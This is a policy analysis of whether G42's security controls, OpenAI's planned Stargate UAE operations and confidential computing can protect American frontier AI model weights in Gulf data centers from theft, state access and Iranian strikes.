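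Alvarez & Marsal cited two AI models from G42's environment, the Arabic language model Jais 2 and the medical model Med42, as evidence that the controls work. Neither is good evidence that the controls protect model weights. Med42 was already public in October 2023, six months before Microsoft and G42 announced the assurance agreement. Jais 2 is an open-weight model, so building it did not test whether G42 can keep weights secret.

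King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia runs its Shaheen III supercomputer under a BIS license, with an outside security consultant, Alvarez & Marsal, that the Commerce Department approved. Alvarez & Marsal wants the government to make such consultants a regular part of large AI projects, which would bring it business, but the arrangement still gives KAUST an outside check. G42 has not named an equivalent for the RTE.

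### What each control stops

Most of the detail about the RTE comes from Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) and a February 2026 release from G42.

| Control | Effect on diversion | Effect on weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-down buildings and physical access controls | Stops people from removing chips | Stops outsiders who need to touch a server |
| Hardware from Western countries only | Little | Closes one route for a Chinese backdoor |
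| Screening of staff and visitors, with no Chinese nationals on staff | Keeps out some insiders | Keeps out some insiders |
| Computing kept separate from cameras and cooling | Little | Closes one route for a remote attacker |
| Encryption to the US standard FIPS 140-2 | None | Protects files in storage or in transit, if G42 applies it to them |
| Logging and live monitoring | Can reveal unapproved use | Can reveal copying, if it covers outgoing traffic |
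| Customer checks | Stop front companies from renting chips | Keep some hostile tenants out of the building |
| Alignment with NIST SP 800-53 | Depends on the controls chosen | Depends on the controls chosen |

Physical security protects chips better than it protects weights, because a terabyte of weights fits on a drive smaller than a phone. G42 has not disclosed whether guards search departing staff for storage devices.

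The ban on Chinese nationals removes one obvious way for China to recruit an insider, but China could still recruit someone of another nationality. The ban also would not stop an employee from copying weights on an Emirati official's orders. Alvarez & Marsal's general model for such sites goes further, with need-to-know limits and monitoring of employees' behavior. G42 lists screening and "strict authorization protocols" but has not described what an authorized employee can do with a tenant's files.

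Physically separating the servers' network from the one used by the cameras and cooling is one of the more useful controls for protecting model weights. Cameras and cooling units contain small computers that are often poorly maintained, and on a shared network an attacker could break into one and try to reach the servers from there. Separation closes that route, but customers still need a connection to the servers to send requests and receive answers, and a thief can attack that too.

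FIPS 140-2, which Semafor called "military-level", is the general US standard for testing encryption components in federal systems. A certificate shows that a component works as designed, but not which files the operator encrypts or who holds the keys. NIST, the US standards agency, has since replaced the standard with FIPS 140-3 and planned to retire the remaining 140-2 certificates in September 2026. More importantly, G42 has not said whether weights stay encrypted while the chips use them, the problem Microsoft's president raised in 2024.

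G42's monitoring system collects data on everything that happens inside the facilities, according to Semafor. For example, G42 can watch for changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to be a national security concern. Training at that scale is hard to hide because it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. G42 would have to spot a theft of model weights in its network records instead, because copying a file barely uses the chips. Neither Semafor nor G42 specifically mentions monitoring outgoing traffic.

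Monitoring on this scale also puts tenants at risk, because the staff who run it may learn a lot about a tenant's systems. According to Alvarez & Marsal, an operator can check how customers use its chips by reading their inputs and outputs, which conflicts with confidentiality and data laws, or by collecting measurements that describe the work without revealing its content. The firm considered the problem of checking use while protecting confidentiality only partly solved.

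Customer checks matter most for preventing diversion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting chips over the cloud as the path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy them. Checks on direct customers miss those customers' own users. If OpenAI rents computing from G42, G42 can check OpenAI, but only OpenAI can check the people who use its models.

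Some of those people may try to copy the model without accessing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, produces only an imitation. The main defense is the developer's limits on each account. G42's controls on the building do not affect distillation.

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalog of security controls for US federal information systems. An agency picks a low, moderate or high baseline based on how much harm a breach would do, adds controls where it needs them, and has an assessor test them. G42 claims alignment with the catalog's "principles" but has not named a baseline or an assessor. The catalog includes an optional control on preventing data from leaving a system, which would be well suited to protecting model weights. G42 told CSIS it had adopted more than 100 controls, but it is not known whether this was one of them.

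### The assurance framework of February 2026

In February 2026 G42 announced "its intent to develop and implement" an assurance framework on top of the RTE. G42 described the RTE's controls in the present tense and almost everything else as a plan.

| Part | What G42 announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RTE controls | Access controls, staff screening, logging and separation | G42 describes them as in place |
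| Location checks | Verify where regulated chips are and who physically controls them | Stated intention |
| Shared view, which G42 calls a Common Operating Picture | Show the location, control and authorized use of chips continuously | Stated intention |
| Cryptographic tracking | Record how regulated clusters use their computing, down to "token-level" | Stated intention |
| Export of the model | Offer the framework to other countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains | Stated intention |

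G42 does not appear to have announced since then that any of the planned parts is running. Alvarez & Marsal estimated that a large AI program starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified operation at scale, mostly because few people know export law, AI security and cloud systems at once. G42 started with the RTE, so it may need less time, but it still may not finish before its chip approval expires in April 2027.

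G42 has not published how the location checks would work. One known method is to time a chip's reply to a signed message. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server near the data center gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, round trip, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. That would rule out China but not Saudi Arabia. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named this kind of check as an option in its approval program for national data-center operators. BIS created that program in the January 2025 export rule and has since removed it, so G42 would now be doing the checks voluntarily.

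The shared view, or common operating picture, is harder to assess because G42 has described it in two ways. In a November 2025 press release, G42 said the chip license built on a common operating picture that the two governments had already developed. Three months later, it wrote that its framework "will establish" one. The earlier statement may have meant a general understanding between officials, and the later one a live record of chips. G42 also promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a screen in Washington to a regular meeting.

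The phrase "token-level tracking" is also ambiguous, because a token is a piece of text in AI but can mean a digital credential in computer security. If G42 meant text, the records would show how much output each cluster produced. An auditor could compare that with the volume of data leaving the building, and a large unexplained difference might mean that someone was copying weights. G42 has not proposed this use; it presented the tracking as a way to show that customers' workloads were authorized.

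Location checks don't protect model weights from being copied. The shared view would help only if it included network traffic, but G42 has listed only the hardware's location, control and use as covered.

### Security levels in G42's own safety framework

G42 has published one document that directly addresses weight theft, its Frontier AI Safety Framework of February 6, 2025. The framework sets four Security Mitigation Levels based on how dangerous a model is, and G42 summarizes them as follows.

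| Level | G42's description |
|---|---|
| 1 | No significant security risk, and a possible candidate for open release |
| 2 | Access controls, attacks by friendly testers and simulated adversaries |
| 3 | Encryption, access that needs more than one person's approval, and "zero-trust" systems, which check every request even from inside the network |
| 4 | "Maximum security measures", which the summary does not list |

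G42 assigns its levels by testing what a model can do, watching for help with biological weapons and for automated hacking that could cause critical damage. These levels are separate from RAND's, although the numbers look similar. At level 3, requiring two people to approve access is a good defense against a single dishonest employee, but not against the employer, who can order both to approve.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies. Eleven of them, including G42, had policies on protecting weights. G42 was also one of seven with conditions under which it would stop developing a model, so on paper it promised more than several American companies did.

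The framework has two weaknesses for the Gulf sites. G42 wrote it for the models it develops, so it does not commit G42 to protecting an American tenant's weights at any level. G42 also mostly judges its own compliance. Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) names the four members of the board that oversees compliance, and all of them hold posts at G42, including its general counsel. METR and the risk group SaferAI advised on the drafting, but that is not a check on whether G42 follows the framework. G42 promised annual external reviews and a transparency report, which would be worth reading for any detail on levels 3 and 4.

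### Confidential computing on Nvidia systems

The RTE controls all rely on G42 to carry them out honestly. G42 screens the staff, keeps the logs and sets the access rules, and its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Confidential computing is different because the processors enforce it and a developer in the United States can check it remotely.

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of any program, including a model's weights. Nvidia's current systems can prevent this in several steps:

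1. The server's main processor sets up an isolated virtual machine and encrypts its memory, so that the operator's own software cannot read it.
2. The Nvidia chip starts in a confidential mode, in which it blocks the operator's access to its memory. Data passes between the main processor and the chip in encrypted form.
3. The chip signs a report with a key that Nvidia built into it. The report identifies the chip and the low-level software it is running, and confirms that the protected mode is on. The main processor signs a similar report on the virtual machine.
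4. The developer checks both signatures from a distance and, as in Anthropic's design, releases the key to the weights only if the reports match what it expects.
5. The protected software decrypts the weights and answers requests.

When done properly, this hides the weights, requests and answers from the host's administrators. They can still see how much data enters and leaves, when it moves, and how much power the machines draw. The signed reports prove that the chip is genuine and which software it is running, but not which country it is in or who has physical access to it. They also cannot show that the approved software is free of flaws, and a bug in the program that answers requests could let a remote attacker read the weights from inside the protected area.

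The published limits matter a great deal if the host might be hostile. Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its next generation, Vera Rubin, would be the first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, covering the main processors, the AI chips and the links between them. This implies that the Blackwell racks planned for Stargate UAE lack rack-wide protection, which is a serious gap for frontier weights because a large model needs many chips at once.

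Physical attacks on the technology can also be cheap. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to watch data passing between a server's main processor and its memory. They recovered keys that the processor uses to sign its reports, and showed that an attacker could then undermine the checks on Nvidia's chips as well. They tested servers with Intel and AMD processors, not Nvidia's own racks. The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system, and G42 could do both at a site that it hosts and operates.

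Confidential computing would still be worth having because an administrator at the site who might otherwise copy the weights with a few commands would need special equipment, time alone with the server and considerable skill. Other staff might also notice.

The encryption that hides a developer's weights from G42 also conflicts with the rest of the RTE, because it would hide what a tenant is doing with American chips, which the monitoring is meant to reveal. G42 could still measure the load on the chips. Alvarez & Marsal argued that a provider remains responsible for access and for checking use even when it cannot see the data, and that confidential computing "strengthens the assurance architecture; it does not replace it".

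G42 does not mention confidential computing in its February release or in the summary of its safety framework. A tenant that operates its own machines could turn it on without G42's help if the hardware supports it, but a tenant that rents machines from Core42 would need Core42 to offer it.

### A limit on outgoing traffic

A thief who breaks in over the network still has to send the weights out. Sending a terabyte takes just over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second. A limit on outgoing traffic therefore helps protect the weights even if the thief has defeated every other defense.

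| Speed of the outgoing link | 1 terabyte of weights | The same weights compressed to a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The last column matters because a thief can store each number in the weights less precisely. The model loses some quality but may still be well worth stealing.

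Text needs very little bandwidth. A token is about four characters, so a 10-megabit-per-second link can carry roughly 300,000 tokens each second, or 300 answers of 1,000 tokens. A developer could therefore give each group of chips that holds a copy of the weights its own slow connection without customers noticing. Images and video need far more bandwidth, so a site that produced them would need a higher limit or separate machines for that work.

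A single limit for the whole site would be much weaker. Suppose a site produced 10 million tokens of text a second, which takes about 320 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that bandwidth could send out a terabyte in seven hours, but customers would lose service and complain. A thief who used only 1% of it would need about 29 days, and might go unnoticed unless someone compared the traffic with the number of tokens produced.

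The traffic limit also works only if it is set in hardware that an attacker cannot reconfigure remotely, and if nobody who wants the weights can change it. If G42 managed the network equipment, it could raise the limit. Anyone with access to the servers could bypass the network by copying the weights to a storage drive. Traffic limits are therefore most useful against remote thieves, and confidential computing is the better protection against the site's own administrators.

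No published term sets a limit. G42 does not mention one in its description of the RTE, its plans for the assurance framework or the summary of its safety framework, and BIS did not include one in the July 2026 rule. The unpublished license conditions or private contracts might set one. OpenAI or Microsoft could also impose a limit on machines it runs without disclosing it.

### G42's controls on RAND's scale

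RAND includes both of these measures at SL4. The table sets the RAND measures already described against the closest control that G42 has published.

| RAND measure | Level | Closest published G42 control | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying | SL3 | Authorization rules, screening and logging | Any limit on what an authorized person can copy |
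| Confidential computing | SL4 | FIPS 140-2 encryption | Encryption of weights in use |
| Hardware limits on the output rate | SL4 | None | The limit itself |
| Weights on a completely isolated network | SL5 | Computing kept separate from cameras and cooling | Isolation from customers and the internet |

The published controls are closest to SL3 because they address insider threats. There is no public evidence that the RTE reaches SL4 or SL5.

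American AI companies may not be much more secure. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, rates the security of frontier AI companies at broadly SL3, which worries the author because the newest models may rival skilled state hackers. A lab that moved its weights to Abu Dhabi would therefore not necessarily be leaving a highly secure environment.

Moving to Abu Dhabi would still add a risk that the comparison leaves out. The landlord there belongs to a group with close ties to the state, and SL3 is not meant to stop attacks by a state. At home, a lab at SL3 can usually assume that its landlord is not working for a foreign intelligence service.

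### Whether the controls were built for chips

G42's own account of the controls is the strongest sign that they were built for chips. It introduced the February 2026 framework as a way to secure the "export, deployment, and stewardship" of American semiconductors, and every new part of the framework tracks hardware or its use. Alvarez & Marsal included controls on trained weights in its general model for such sites, but listed them under the risk of diversion, next to supply-chain records and hardware inventories. The concern there seems to be that a customer might train a model on American chips and take it somewhere Washington has not approved. An American lab with weights in Abu Dhabi worries instead about losing a model it trained at home.

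The same firm named protecting trained weights from copying and distillation as one of two problems that the field has "not yet solved". It added that proving where the chips are is necessary but not sufficient. The admission is more credible because it comes from people who helped build the RTE and have a commercial interest in praising it.

G42's spokesperson told Semafor in 2025 that the controls provide "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". Diversion covers smuggled chips, and misuse covers customers who rent chips for banned purposes. The statement does not cover weight theft, because a technician who copies a tenant's model has not misused a chip.

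Al Kaissi's answer is better. He told The National (2024) that the environment was meant to reduce the risks of "diversion or access". At the Aspen Security Forum in 2026 he distinguished physical security, which deals with diversion, from "logical security", which deals with access to the systems. Copying weights requires access, so access controls protect them against outsiders and unauthorized staff. He does not address staff G42 has authorized or G42's own management.

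Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, defended the framework before the House foreign affairs committee. According to Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, he called it a voluntary pilot and said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" that nobody was improperly accessing clusters that G42 uses and owns. If officials could see every login, they might well spot a theft of weights. But G42 had announced the framework only the day before he testified, and because the pilot is voluntary, officials have no right to keep watching if G42 ends it. His description may also exclude Stargate UAE, because OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

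Helberg added that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China. That supports trusting the UAE to prevent diversion, since the two governments want much the same thing there. It is weaker support for trusting the UAE with model weights, because the Emirati state could want its own copy of a frontier model without wanting to help China.

After Washington made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, Alvarez & Marsal advised data-center operators that computing under an institution's own control is safer than a cloud service, since no foreign provider can switch it off. That gives a Gulf government good reason to want models stored locally and under its own control. But the developer of a secret model would then lose the ability to cut off access, and escaping that cutoff is much of what a thief would gain by stealing the model.

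G42 could answer part of the criticism by publishing whether it limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold tenants' weights, and whether tenants can keep their own encryption keys. This information would matter to an American lab deciding what to store there, and publishing it wouldn't help an attacker much.

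## Who builds, owns, staffs and guards the sites

G42's published controls depend on the people who carry them out, so it matters who employs those people. No partner in Stargate UAE has said who will employ the project's technicians and guards. The war with Iran is also a problem, because an attack can force staff to leave a data center and its machines behind.

### The layers of Stargate UAE

The Abu Dhabi Media Office said in May 2025 that the cluster "will be built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle", as quoted in Varghese's *Stargate UAE*. G42 also said it would pay for the buildings, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

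G42 is building the campus through its subsidiary Khazna. In August 2026 Khazna's commercial chief, Greg Jasmin, said the company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and was installing equipment in them, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He said the campus also depends on infrastructure that Khazna does not provide, such as power generation, transmission lines and network links to users abroad.

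The partners have not announced who owns the chips. *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists them as "likely owned by G42 and used by OpenAI." Owning the chips would not give G42 a login to them, but G42's export status would matter more to the site. Epoch expects the site to grow to 1,000 megawatts by early 2028, so most of the chips would probably arrive after G42's license-free approval is due to expire in April 2027.

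The land is the least documented part of the project, and no partner appears to have named its owner. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

| Layer | Who holds it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Not public | The Straits Times gives the location only |
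| Building | G42, through Khazna | Announced |
| Power | Emirati utilities, using nuclear, solar and gas | Fuels from Varghese, suppliers inferred |
| Chips | Probably G42, with Nvidia as supplier | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Network | Cisco supplies it, but its manager is not public | Varghese |
| Cloud software | Probably Oracle | Inferred from its role as operator |
| Model | OpenAI | Inferred from its role as user |
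| Perimeter | Not public, but probably Khazna or its contractors | Inferred from Khazna's other sites |
| Air defense | Probably the Emirati armed forces | Inferred from the redesign in The Straits Times |

The American companies seem to control the software and the model, while Emirati parties control most of what surrounds them. Whoever controls the building and the power can stop the model from running, but would have to exploit a flaw in the inner layers to copy it.

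### What OpenAI and Oracle would do as operators

Running a data center includes looking after the building, including its cooling, doors and guards; installing servers and replacing failed parts; and running the software that controls which programs and customers use the machines. The partners have not said which of these jobs "operate" covers.

Khazna seems to regard running the building as its own responsibility. Speaking about Khazna's data centers in general, Jasmin said it was "not for someone else" to run them, and described a control platform that monitors energy, cooling, equipment and security. If the same is true of Stargate UAE, Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, will run the building while OpenAI and Oracle run the computers in it.

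Khazna's operations team has a little over 230 specialists for more than 30 data centers, or about eight per site. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes four or five people, so eight could cover one or two posts. Khazna probably relies on contractors for much of the guarding, but it has not named any.

OpenAI has little experience running data centers itself. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* relayed a report that the American Stargate joint venture had hired no staff and that OpenAI was relying on cloud partners. Oracle, a cloud provider, is therefore more likely than OpenAI to employ the people who work on the servers in Abu Dhabi.

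Repair work matters most for the security of the weights, because parts fail every day in a cluster this size and a technician who replaces a drive takes away the old one with whatever is stored on it. If Oracle's own employees do the repairs, Khazna's staff have little reason to enter the server halls. But landlords often sell repair work to their tenants as a service. If Oracle bought it from Khazna, G42's staff would handle the machines that hold OpenAI's weights, even though the site's operator would still be American.

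These arrangements may not be settled yet. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had not signed a lease, well over a year after the announcement. The Russian agency PRIME's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its plans to rent the site. Both accounts are second-hand. OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress", which is possible without a signed lease.

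If OpenAI has not signed a lease, that would be bad for G42 but useful for weight security, because OpenAI has the most bargaining power before it signs. A lease is the natural place to settle who may enter the data halls, who does the repairs and what happens in an emergency.

### What the Emirati state could do without the operator's consent

The Emirati government could lawfully enter the building. Police and prosecutors in the UAE, as in most countries, can search premises and seize property in a criminal case, and governments usually have wider powers in wartime. None of the published terms exempts the campus from these powers. An American operator could object, but probably to an Emirati court, and an Emirati company owns the building.

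Other governments have agreed to such exemptions. Estonia keeps copies of its core databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). A similar agreement for Abu Dhabi would make a forced entry an open breach between two governments, though it would not stop soldiers. It would also be hard to get. Jesse Marks, the Rihla analyst, called it "a big ask" for a country to host sensitive computing that it cannot see.

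The state may also be able to gain access more discreetly, because Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In principle, he could have the landlord's staff do what the police would need legal authority to do, and the operator might never find out. No public evidence suggests that he has done this.

What the state would gain depends on the method and on where the developer keeps its encryption keys.

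After drones hit an Amazon data center in March 2026, the authorities switched off its electricity to contain the fire, according to a technical blog, The Network DNA's *AWS data centers hit by drone strikes* (2026). This was an emergency measure, not coercion. Cutting the power stops the service but is a poor way to steal weights, because the chips' memory is erased when the power goes off. If the servers need a key from the United States to load the model again, the developer can refuse to send it.

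**Entering the halls.** Unless confidential computing is on, anyone who could log in to a running server as an administrator could copy the weights.

**Pressuring staff.** Most workers in the UAE are foreigners who need a visa to live there, so the authorities could threaten a technician with expulsion as well as prosecution. Oracle's American employees would face the same pressure. A developer can protect its staff and its weights by making sure nobody in the country can release a key.

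If the state seized the equipment, the drives would be useless without the encryption keys, but the chips would still be valuable. If G42 owns the chips, the state would have little need to seize them, since G42 could end the lease and keep the machines.

A sudden raid is less dangerous to well-encrypted weights than months of covert access to machines that stay switched on. The raid becomes the greater danger if the operator keeps its keys in the same building, because raiders could then capture both the keys and the weights. No partner has said where the keys will be kept.

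### Why Abu Dhabi might hold back

The UAE wants more American chips, which gives it a strong reason not to interfere with the operator. Nearly all of its supply traces back to Nvidia, and EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. Only 200 of the campus's planned 5,000 megawatts are close to opening, and seizing an American company's servers would put the rest at risk.

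Emirati officials make the same case. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). An ambassador would be expected to say this, so G42's removal of Huawei equipment is better evidence. The company paid for the removal, and reversing it would be expensive.

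This argument is convincing about open seizure but weaker about secret copying, because Washington can only punish a theft it knows about. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects the ambiguity over G42's status to last as long as the United States sees commercial interest "without evidence of risk", but a careful thief would leave no such evidence.

The restraint could also fade. Chips that are already installed keep working without further approval, so the UAE will have less to lose as the campus fills up, while American companies will have more customers and equipment at risk there. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the American cloud companies and the Gulf, and finds a complete reversal of American policy hard to imagine. Abu Dhabi might therefore expect a mild response if it were caught.

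Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, has argued since before the war that these projects make the United States too dependent on other countries, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

### The 2026 strikes and the threat to Stargate UAE

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

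A second group of Amazon facilities in Bahrain went down in April, taking the company's whole Bahrain region offline. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

Iran has cited the American connection as a reason for these attacks. Its Revolutionary Guard said it struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because the site had helped provide intelligence to the US military. In late March the Guard published a list of 18 possible corporate targets, including G42. In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map that purported to show the site.

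An American operator therefore somewhat reduces the risk of the host government getting the weights, but may increase the risk of an attack by giving Iran a reason to strike the building. Handing the site to G42 would probably not remove that reason, since G42 was on the list too.

Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, citing six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said that a network of data centers across the country would probably replace the single site. Officials were also considering:

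- building some facilities underground, and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains
- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
- blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling

Two of Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead with some protection against air attack, and the later phases to be spread out. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

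G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". Both accounts can be true, because a company can build the first phase on schedule while its government revises plans for the rest. Jasmin also said every Khazna data center had kept running through the conflict. G42 and Humain have announced plans to harden their facilities, but neither has described the new protections.

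OpenAI and Oracle would depend on the Emirati armed forces for air defense, and perhaps on the American forces at Al Dhafra, because neither company could realistically run its own. This would be true whatever control the lease gave them inside the building. Operators in Saudi Arabia have a similar problem. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned Yemeni group, have sharply increased their attacks on the kingdom and forced it to postpone its main investment conference.

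### Weights in a damaged or evacuated data center

If a developer loses a copy of its model in a strike, the danger is that someone else recovers it. The loss itself matters little, because the developer still has the original at home.

In the September update that Tom's Hardware reproduced, Amazon said it could not restore access to data in the damaged zone, but it did not say what had happened to the drives. Someone holding a drive may still be able to read data that its owner cannot reach. A drive can survive a fire or a flood in a nearby room, and a specialist can sometimes recover data from one that no longer starts.

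A strike also brings in people the operator did not choose, such as firefighters, police, engineers and salvage crews. Amazon wrote in *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* that it was "working closely with local authorities" while putting its staff's safety first. This is responsible, but it leaves the local authorities in a strong position at the site. A host government that wanted a few drives would have an excuse to be in the building, and the operator might assume the fire had destroyed the missing drives.

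Accounting for every drive in a wrecked building would be difficult. Just Security estimates that 100 megawatts would support 35,000 chips, so the 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE would hold about 70,000. Nvidia puts four of these chips in each server, which makes about 17,500 servers. Servers often store part of a model locally so that they can restart quickly. If each server used one drive for this, the operator would have about 17,500 drives to find.

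The operator could not rely on erasing the weights after a strike. Overwriting a solid-state drive is unreliable because the drive keeps spare storage that ordinary commands do not reach, and nobody can overwrite a drive that will not switch on. Shredding works, but someone has to reach the drives first. It is better to encrypt the weights from the start and destroy the key if something goes wrong, which makes every stored copy unreadable at once, provided no copy of the key is at the site.

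An evacuation creates a different risk, because the machines may be undamaged. If Oracle's staff left in a hurry while the power stayed on, Khazna's staff or Emirati soldiers could be alone for weeks with servers that still held decrypted weights. A safe evacuation would run in this order:

1. Move customers' requests to another site.
2. Stop the model and cancel the keys.
3. Switch off the servers, so that their memory empties.
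4. Withdraw the staff.

Engineers in the United States could do the first two steps remotely, and possibly the third, as long as the network was working, but a strike might cut the network first. It would be safer for keys to expire every few hours unless the developer renews them, and for the software to wipe the weights from memory when the keys expire. A site that lost contact would then shut its model down without waiting for a command. But a broken cable would also stop the service, even without an attack, and customers who bought a local service for its reliability would object.

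The operator may have no time for any of this. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon began advising its customers in Bahrain to leave after the first strike in March, and that most had moved before the second group of facilities failed in April. Customers whose data was in the first UAE buildings to be hit had no such warning. The developer would have to put these protections in place before sending any weights.

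### Spreading the campus across more sites

Dispersal protects computing power, because one missile can no longer disable the whole campus, but it makes weights harder to guard. RAND recommended in 2024 that developers keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. If every site served the same models, the redesign would go against that advice by putting copies of the weights at every site.

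Splitting the same computing capacity across smaller sites would not change the number of copies much, since that depends mostly on how many chips answer requests, but it would add buildings to protect. Each would need its own guards, vetted technicians, network controls and emergency plan, and a thief would need to breach only the weakest one. If each site had, for illustration, a 2% chance of losing a copy in a given year, ten sites would have a combined risk of about 18%, assuming their risks were independent. Smaller sites might, however, be less attractive targets.

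Trained staff may be the tightest constraint. Khazna increased its operations team from 20 people to more than 230 in under twelve months, and now has to prepare for much larger buildings. Splitting 5 gigawatts among many locations would mean quickly hiring even more people for jobs with access to the machines or the rooms around them.

Underground sites have fewer entrances, so guards can control access more easily, and the rock protects the drives as well as the servers. But they are harder for outsiders to monitor. Epoch AI bases its estimates for Stargate UAE partly on satellite images, which would reveal much less about a data center inside a mountain. If the military's computing shared such a site with an American company's, the operator would probably also have less say over who entered.

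A developer could avoid much of the extra risk by keeping its secret weights at one or two well-guarded sites and using the others for models that anyone can download. Users in the UAE would notice little delay, because a signal crosses the country in a few thousandths of a second. But those sites would then be more valuable targets for thieves and for Iran.

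## Whether frontier weights will be stored in the Gulf

OpenAI will run three of its closed models on chips inside the UAE for customers who request it, so copies of those weights are almost certainly stored there. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September 2026, is not one of the three. No technical limit keeps it out, because one rack of the chips Washington has already approved could hold several copies of a very large model. OpenAI and its rivals can therefore choose whether to send their newest weights to the Gulf, and none of them appears to have promised not to.

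### Three ways to use a Gulf data center

A developer could use data centers in the Gulf to train a frontier model, to serve one, or to serve only older and smaller models, and a thief would gain something different in each case.

| Use | What has to be on site | What a thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Unfinished weights, saved copies, training software and often the data | A model that nobody has released, and help in building the next one |
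| Serving a frontier model | Finished weights in the chips' memory | One of the best models in the world, without the developer's controls |
| Serving older or smaller models | Finished weights of those models | A model that rivals may have matched already, or that anyone can download |

Training exposes a model's weights the most, because many people need access to the weights and code during the weeks or months engineers spend watching a run and fixing faults. A developer that only runs a finished model to answer requests can keep the weights sealed inside a small program that almost nobody can access.

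No American developer appears to have announced plans to train a frontier model in the Gulf. The Stargate UAE partners promised inference, but OpenAI described the wider Stargate project as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which leaves room for training later. Zanon notes that large training runs work best when the chips sit close together. Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller sites would therefore make it less useful for training.

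Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a small amount of extra training, falls between training and serving. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might carry content restrictions. OpenAI fine-tunes an existing model for such a project rather than retraining it, so the result has nearly all the original's abilities and would be about as valuable to a thief.

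It is unclear where OpenAI would do this tuning or whether G42's staff would handle the weights. They would not need to, because G42 could supply example conversations and leave the tuning to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI already serves from the UAE

With data residency, OpenAI stores a customer's files and conversations in a chosen region. With inference residency, it also processes the customer's requests on chips in that region, so the weights must be there.

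OpenAI extended its data-storage promise to the UAE in October 2025, according to the updates on its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). When VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* covered the expansion, only customers in the United States could keep inference in their own region. Customers in Europe gained that option in January 2026, and those in the UAE only in August.

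At the end of August, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only GPT-5.2 for the UAE, a model from December 2025, judging by its version number. By the end of October, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5, dated April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna there. In late November, *Your data*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, listed all three for processing in the UAE. Judging by the names, Luna is the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, which also include Sol and Terra.

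The best large model on the UAE list was therefore more than eight months old in August and about six months old in October. None of the three is a frontier model today, but GPT-5.5 is close to the frontier.

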